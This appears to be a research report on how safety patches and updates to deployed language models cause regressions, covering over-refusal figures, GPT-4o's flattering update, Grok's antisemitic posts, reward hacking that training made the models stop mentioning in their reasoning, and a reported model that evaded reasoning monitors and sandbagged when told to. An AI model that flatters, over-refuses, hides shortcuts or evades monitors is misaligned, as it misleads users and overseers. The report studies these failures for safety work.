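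Nadaf found some support for the idea of a shared character in Qwen2.5-14B. He measured how the model's internal activity differed between prompts that described the speaker as reckless and prompts that described the speaker as careful. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects, even before any harmful training. When he blocked this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

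This is good evidence that broad misalignment depended on something already present in that model. Blocking the pattern isn't yet a usable safeguard for developers, because it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Trying to remove the misalignment from the weights after training didn't work. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast between the two kinds of code. His models gave misaligned answers slightly more often after training on the educational version.

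In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This suggests that the model may use many of the same internal mechanisms for both.

The effect is still easy to produce in some models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Even after the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, it gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

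Other models barely change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. They scored each change as a share of how much worse the model could have got:

(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

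A model that behaved badly in 20% of tests before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models scored lowest, which is encouraging. But because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, the training method changed less of it than of the other models, which may explain its low score. Ministral-3-14B had also lost some of its general ability, so part of its high score may come from confused answers rather than malicious ones.

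One behaviour could change a lot even when the average was low. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. Most earlier studies reported a single misalignment rate from a short list of questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical rates on such a list, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A developer that tracks one overall safety score could therefore miss a serious regression in one behaviour.

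Emergent misalignment is only indirect evidence about safety patches, because it usually comes from training on bad answers, while a patch trains the model on good ones. Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, and this caused almost no misalignment. A developer that trains a model to refuse a jailbreak therefore has little reason to expect the model to start praising violence, and it is more likely that the model will start refusing harmless requests.

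### Can a repair stay local?

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October 2026, tests for this side effect. An ideal patch would block a jailbreak and its close variants without affecting how the model handles similar harmless requests. The researchers first needed jailbreaks that worked on the model being patched, since a model may already refuse a prompt that worked on another.

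The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed unsuitable ones and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. An automated filter found 6,380 cases in which a model had given a harmful answer. The researchers ranked these by how useful the answer would be to somebody planning harm, then checked the top 200 for each model by hand and kept 50 per model, for a total of 400 verified failures.

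For each failure, they test the repaired model on 30 prompts:

- The original prompt and 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and versions with spelling mistakes. The model should refuse all of these.
- Five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original.
- Five harmless prompts that use its most alarming words, for example in a factual question.

Canesse and colleagues tried four repair methods on four of the models. All four methods use activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers also ran MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, before and after each repair. Four of the sixteen results show how differently a repair can turn out:

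| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.3 points |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.2 points |

After the repair, Llama refused far more of the harmful prompts, and its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, barely changed. But it also refused 29.2% of the similar harmless prompts, up from 2.9%, which a developer who tested only harmful prompts and MMLU would have missed. The repaired Mistral still answered nearly all the harmless prompts but lost a lot of general knowledge. Developers therefore need to test both general knowledge and harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

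The best results show that a repair can be fairly precise. On Qwen, AlphaSteer stopped most harmful variants and caused few extra refusals. It did much worse on Llama, where it made the model refuse many harmless prompts because they had the same structure as a harmful one. A method that works well on one model may therefore need to be tested again on another.

PatchBench provides less evidence about retraining, which changes the weights and could do more or less damage than steering. Its harmful variants are also rewordings of a known request, so a good score doesn't mean a patch would stop a new kind of jailbreak. But a developer could use the same 30-prompt test on any patch, and it would probably reveal false positives like those that followed the June patch to Fable 5.

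### Ways to contain the damage

Developers can reduce interference by including old behaviour in the training. Two common methods are replay, which mixes in old examples with the answers the developer wants, and distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's outputs. A developer can combine them by training the model to minimise:

error on new examples + *β* × error on old examples + *α* × difference from the old model

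Setting *β* to zero turns off replay, and setting *α* to zero turns off distillation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the methods by adding 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each new task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows averages over three of the six task orders. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

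| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay made Mistral much safer than it was originally, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Distillation mostly preserved the old behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Distillation is therefore a sensible choice when the old model already behaves well. A developer that wants to correct the old behaviour needs replay or a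 similar method, and has to watch for extra refusals.

The mix of examples also matters. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples together with distillation in two of the task orders tested on Mistral, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the new tasks were similar under all the methods, so protecting old behaviour did not stop the models from learning them.

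Another approach restricts how the weights can change. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original instruction and safety training, and uses the difference to filter later updates. Applied to Llama after the three tasks, it cut attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not help Mistral. A stricter setting returned Mistral's attack success to about its original level in one task order, so developers would probably have to tune the method for each model.

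Developers can also limit changes in a model's answers directly. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to repair a model from one reported failure when an attacker has planted hidden triggers through the training data. They warn that simple fine-tuning often suppresses the reported case but leaves the trigger working elsewhere. Their method creates more examples containing the suspected trigger and trains the model to refuse them. It also penalises changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger.

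A developer could instead keep the old model and use its answer when the new one seems likely to be wrong, an approach that *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions in its summary of earlier work. But the old model will also get some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. If the update was a security patch, using the old model would also bring back the exploit unless the developer protected that model separately.

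### Small removable patches

The most easily reversible option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and add a small component that the developer can remove. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, did this with the learned prefix that blocked all the jailbreaks in their tests. The prefix is 50 artificial words, each a list of trainable numbers, added in front of every prompt. Deleting it restores the original model exactly.

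Training the prefix takes two stages. The first trains it to make the model copy a safer model's answers. The second uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe answer more likely. The developer needs only the safer model's answers, not its weights, and the two models can come from different families.

For Llama-2-7B, the prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours to train and was 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 96 GPU-hours and 13 gigabytes for a full replacement model. The prefix cut the rate of toxic answers on a set of difficult prompts from 92.5% to 18.3%, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 45.7% to 45.1%.

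A removable patch can still do harm while it is in use, because the prefix affects every prompt. On another model, Aya-23-8B, the toxic rate fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 49.4% to 44.0%, and the score on the computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%. A developer could at least undo this damage at once by removing the prefix.

The prefixes also don't combine well, which is a more serious problem for rapid patching. In a separate test, Arif and colleagues trained a prefix on Llama-2-7B to reduce toxicity, and the toxic rate fell from 100% to 43%. When they then trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though replay kept toxicity examples in the training at half their earlier share.

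 Without replay, it was also 58%, so the old examples had given no protection on this measure.

After a third round of training, meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, the model answered 94% of those requests safely, but the toxic rate reached 85% and most of the first patch's benefit was lost. Freezing each prefix and adding another one led to an even higher toxic rate of 93%. Averaging three separately trained prefixes into one failed almost completely, with a toxic rate of 99% and safe answers to only 8% of harmful requests, compared with 10% without any patch.

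A developer that released these three patches in sequence and tested only the newest each time would have recorded three successes. It would have had to rerun the toxicity tests after the third patch to notice that the first had largely stopped working.

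## What has gone wrong when deployed models were updated?

OpenAI caused one of the best-documented regressions in deployed AI models while trying to make ChatGPT more helpful, xAI blamed another on old code, and Anthropic caused several through faults in the software around its models. None of these came from a safety patch, but safety patches go through much the same release process, so the cases show what a company's tests can miss.

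### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, fed their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

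An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6. The developer tries two new signals based on what users like, and on both the honest answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so a developer that tested the signals separately would approve both. But if both are added and each gets 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

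The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to ordinary people could pass them.

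None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from those the company wanted.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, and now calls this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured whether users liked the answers, which training had already rewarded.

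OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty model for up to five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

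### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a statement in which xAI blamed a software update. According to xAI, a change to code that fed into the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, brought back instructions that the company had stopped using, and these altered how Grok interpreted people's posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company later removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt.

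People on X saw the posts as they appeared. In its first statement, xAI credited X users with helping it find problems quickly and said it had acted "since being made aware of the content", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

The old code may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 9 July, Musk said instead that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked. All three could have contributed. xAI could have tested the effects of the first two separately by running Grok with only one set of instructions at a time.

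According to xAI, this update was not a safety patch and did not change the model. A company that runs its regression suite only when it retrains a model would therefore not have tested the update.

### Faults that look like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

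- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- Misconfigured servers corrupted some output. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A flaw in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations for a particular chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

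Some of Claude's answers contained odd characters or broken code, and others were worse than they should have been. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it find the faults.

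Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, which are supposed to give answers of the same quality. The reports were confusing at first because each fault had different symptoms and affected different hardware at a different rate. Retraining the model wouldn't have solved the problem, although someone who compared Claude's answers in July and late August could easily have concluded that Anthropic had retrained it.

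A second episode, in spring 2026, affected the coding tool Claude Code and two related products. Users again thought the model had got worse, but the causes were three changes to the products, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains:

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Why | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Some users faced very long waits | Claude seemed less intelligent |
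| 26 March to 10 April | Deleted old reasoning when a user resumed a session idle for over an hour | To make resuming faster | A bug deleted it on every later turn too, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Added strict length limits to the system prompt | The new Opus 4.7 was wordy | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic added the length limits to patch a known fault, though not a safety one. The limits passed several weeks of internal tests. During the later investigation, staff deleted lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the limits.

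Small drops in performance are hard to detect with few tests. Suppose a model passes 70% of coding tasks and an update lowers this to 67%. If the developer tests each version on a separate random set of 100 tasks, chance alone will often produce a bigger difference. The developer would need about 1,900 tasks per version for the drop to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Using the same tasks for both versions usually reduces the number needed.

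The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff. Many staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public, and the bug appeared only in old sessions (InfoQ, 2026). Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later used its own models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

In this case, users had better evidence than Anthropic got from its tests. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. InfoQ says the symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's explanation, although the explanation doesn't confirm all her claims.

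### Changed habits and lost ability

Outsiders usually have only a model's answers to go on. The best-known attempt to compare versions this way is from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the changes in GPT-4 were very large:

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
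| Answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered them under a known jailbreak | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that ran after removal of surrounding text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Told prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

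Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured changes in behaviour, not lost ability. A model gets most of its abilities from its original training, which takes months and isn't repeated. Developers then fine-tune the model regularly, and this can change which abilities it uses for a given prompt.

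The code results support the objection. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and in the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure because the code no longer ran as delivered. Once they removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one.

The prime-number test had a different flaw. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, 500 of them, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite. They concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

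Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many were even or otherwise easy to recognise, and the March version could apparently recognise those. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30.

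Even this drop happened largely because the June version no longer worked through the problem when asked to. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without a request to reason step by step, the March version scored only 59.6%, so the loss of step-by-step reasoning accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

A change in a model's habits can still do damage. If a company's product runs GPT-4's code automatically, the product will fail when GPT-4 adds formatting marks, even if the code has improved. Narayanan and Kapoor note that users are affected too, since they may have spent a long time finding prompts that work and then have to find new ones.

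GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but the model changed its answers to 12.2% of the questions. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions must have gone from a right answer to a wrong one. Random variation probably doesn't explain changes on this scale. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed.

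A safety patch may have caused some of the changes in GPT-4. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, which would explain why the model refused more sensitive questions and resisted the jailbreak better. The same layer could also have caused a large rise in false positives by making the model refuse to give opinions. But the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and their results don't connect the safety changes to the formatting marks or the missing reasoning. GPT-3.5 became slightly less likely to refuse sensitive questions asked without the jailbreak, answering 2% of them in March and 8% in June.

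### Newer comparisons

Updates can also improve a model without anyone outside the company knowing. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-5 through a model name that OpenAI provides for developers and can point at a newer version. Another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 20-turn conversations. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By early October, it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour.

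GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months, so a change in the test is an unlikely explanation. The reversal was good for users, but it meant the August results were out of date by October. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so an accurate outside test can still describe behavior that most users never see.

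In 2023, researchers reported that attacks in languages with little training data succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. In December 2025, Said and Sani looked for the same weakness in three newer models. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, they wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, each in four wordings, and gave them to the models in English and Hausa.

| Model | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Hausa |
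|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% |

GPT-5.1 still had the old weakness, while Claude did better in Hausa than in English. Each percentage comes from 240 prompts. If the prompts were independent, GPT-5.1's gap would be about 3.3 standard errors and Claude's about 1.7, so Claude's better result in Hausa could be chance. The prompts are related, so this is only a rough guide. Said and Sani relied mainly on an AI judge, which agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample and missed some harmful answers.

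Said and Sani suggest a "patching cycle" in which developers closed the gap by training newer models on the published attacks. This is a plausible hypothesis, but they didn't test earlier versions of the three models and couldn't see what data the companies had used. They also suspect that Claude refuses more in Hausa because it is less certain what the user means. If so, Hausa speakers may also get more refusals of harmless requests, which a test made up only of harmful prompts can't detect.

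OpenAI has published some of the most useful version-by-version figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, compares the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with earlier models and two updates to one of them. The scores below are shares of safe answers on deliberately difficult tests:

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
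|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 |

On self-harm, the share of unsafe messages tripled between June and August, from 3.3% to 9.9%, which OpenAI calls a statistically significant regression. OpenAI did not see the same change when it tried the model on real users, and it released the model while still investigating the difference. Both results could be right, because the test used simulated users designed to provoke bad answers, and such conversations may be too rare in an ordinary trial for an increase to show up.

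OpenAI mostly corrected a regression in the gore scores, but it then partly returned. OpenAI also added a separate safeguard around the new model to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users. It treated the rise in unsafe answers on extremism, from 5.7% to 9.4%, as statistically insignificant. This means the test could not rule out chance, but a real regression may still have occurred.

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and ran them without the safeguards around the models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users see such answers. They also can't show what caused a change, since OpenAI had replaced the whole model.

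GPT-6 Astra got better at resisting jailbreaks, but its reasoning became harder to monitor. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them too.

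The system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol could. Astra scored 60.9% on a test of this, up from Sol's 16.1%, Forkast reports.

The evidence that monitoring got worse is strong, but it doesn't show that Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This second result would be less reassuring if the flags came from a monitor that relies on Astra's written reasoning, because that reasoning now reveals less.

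The monitoring decline could have come from the jailbreak training, from other changes in the same release, or from a combination. OpenAI had also changed the original training data and the way it graded answers during later training. Forkast reports that Astra uses a new design called recurrent depth, which makes its internal processing harder to read.

### Why it is hard to blame a patch

To show that a patch caused a regression, a company has to compare two systems that differ only in the patch. Anthropic came close to this when it deleted single lines from Claude Code's system prompt. Its June 2026 patch to Fable 5 is the clearest case of a safety patch making a deployed system worse in some way. Anthropic had replaced a classifier and left the main model unchanged, so it could say with some confidence that the patch had increased false positives.

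New model versions rarely allow such a comparison. If a company combines ten changes in one update, it can test each one separately, but it can't test all 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have come from a combination of changes. Outsiders often don't know what the changes in an update were.

They also have to rule out chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, considers a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The apparent doubling could come from random variation or from mistakes by the AI judge that scores the answers, so he first tests the unchanged model against itself.

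Kaplan tried his method on two small open models that he had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, and he could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. The models had become more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, which a single overall score would not have shown. One model's answers looked almost unchanged when it reasoned first, but clearly worse when it didn't. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, the one most people use. If it had tested only at the highest setting, it might have missed some of the regressions.

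The published incidents show that updates can make a model worse, sometimes in ways that weeks of testing don't catch. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody outside the companies knows how many updates were made. Six published failures would be a rate of 6% if companies had made 100 updates and 0.06% if they had made 10,000. The rate is uncertain even for GPT-4o. OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, with one known failure, but it had no release test for sycophancy during that time and could have missed milder cases.

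The record is also biased towards failures that users could see. Flattery, antisemitic posts and broken code led to public complaints. The record would be much less likely to include a patch that made a model slightly worse at recognising a suicidal user in a long conversation, or one that reopened an old jailbreak only a few people knew about. To estimate how often safety patches cause regressions, researchers would need before-and-after results for every patch, including those where nothing went wrong.

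## Can training against a failure hide it instead of removing it?

Developers can train a model only against failures that somebody has noticed, just as the public record of bad updates includes only those that somebody noticed. Any change that stops people noticing a failure therefore looks like progress, even if the model has only learned to hide it.

The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind GPT-4o's flattery, where a grader scores the model's attempts. Suppose a coding model sometimes takes a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. The developer adds a monitor, usually another model, and lowers the score whenever the monitor spots a shortcut. The coding model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by taking shortcuts that the monitor misses. If those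 shortcuts are easier, training will often reinforce them, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

Some researchers expect this to get worse with repetition. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a ratchet in which developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, and so select for models whose misbehaviour they don't catch. Cold Takes' *Appendices* predicts that training ever more powerful models on human feedback and automated rewards would eventually lead to an AI takeover, even if developers tested for unintended behaviour and trained it away. That prediction is about future systems, but the selection step is simple enough to test on current ones.

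Fine-tuning on written examples carries less of this risk because it pushes the model towards a particular answer, such as a refusal, instead of rewarding any answer that escapes a penalty. It can still leave unnoticed failures in place.

### Visible and silent failures

Even a patch that hides no failures can make the remaining ones harder to find. In an invented example, a model has 100 failures, 80 visible to the developer's monitor and 20 silent. Training removes 90% of the visible failures and none of the silent ones. The last column of the table shows a worse case, in which ten of the visible failures become silent instead of disappearing.

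| | Before the patch | After, nothing concealed | After, ten concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Silent failures | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All failures | 100 | 28 | 38 |
| Silent share | 20% | 71% | 79% |

The developer measures a 90% fall in failures in both cases, but the real fall is 72% if the patch conceals nothing and 62% if it conceals ten failures. Each further patch removes a smaller share of the real failures. If the developer started from the 28 failures in the middle column and again removed 90% of the visible ones, the real total would fall by only 26%.

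An increase in the share of failures that are silent doesn't prove concealment. In the middle column, that share rises to 71% even though no failure changes form. An increase in the number of silent failures is better evidence.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google saw signs of such a rise by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from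 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. If training had only removed open shortcuts and left the 11 silent ones alone, the total would have had to fall to about 31 to produce the same silent share. These counts are rough because the features are only an indirect sign of shortcuts, but they point to concealment.

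Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalised run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can produce more of them without any monitor. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

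OpenAI had found the same danger in deliberate experiments in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the pressure was light. Under too much pressure, the agents stopped stating their intent but still took shortcuts at a significant rate. Before such training, models were often open about their intent. According to OpenAI's *Chain of thought monitoring*, some wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a task.

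### A hundred rounds of patches

An exploit can also persist in new forms that satisfy each new rule. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes to fictional worlds.

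In each round, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far, then writes strategies for getting a high score. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out what each strategy would achieve and scores the result. A strategy that breaks a patch gets no reward, and training makes higher-scoring strategies more likely. The software then writes a rule against each successful exploit and adds it to the list of patches for the next round.

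On the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of the amendments that the researchers had removed. Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches by the end | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
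| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The patches did some good. In all five systems, the model got its best score by the halfway point, and in four of them the pass rate in the last round was 0%. But the model kept finding new loopholes, and its later, lower-scoring strategies often used the same mechanism as earlier ones while sounding more compliant.

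Liu and colleagues blame patches that addressed the wording of an exploit or its visible effect on the score, but not its mechanism. In the drug-patent system, the first patch limited how often a company could trigger a 30-month delay to a cheaper generic drug, as a US law had done in 2003. Later patches restricted payments to rivals for staying off the market, and then the use of reformulated drugs to extend protection. All three tactics delay cheaper competition, so a company banned from using one has the same incentive to try another. A lasting patch therefore has to change what the system rewards.

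Harsher penalties didn't solve the problem either. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole, but the model still recovered most of the historical ones. When asked to check its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average.

The study is a harsh test of patching because training rewards the model for getting around the patches. This is closer to a developer repairing a training task each time a model finds a shortcut than to how a company normally fixes a jailbreak. The simulation also simplifies real institutions, and language models did the scoring and matching, so Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate real-world damage.

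### When training does not hide failures

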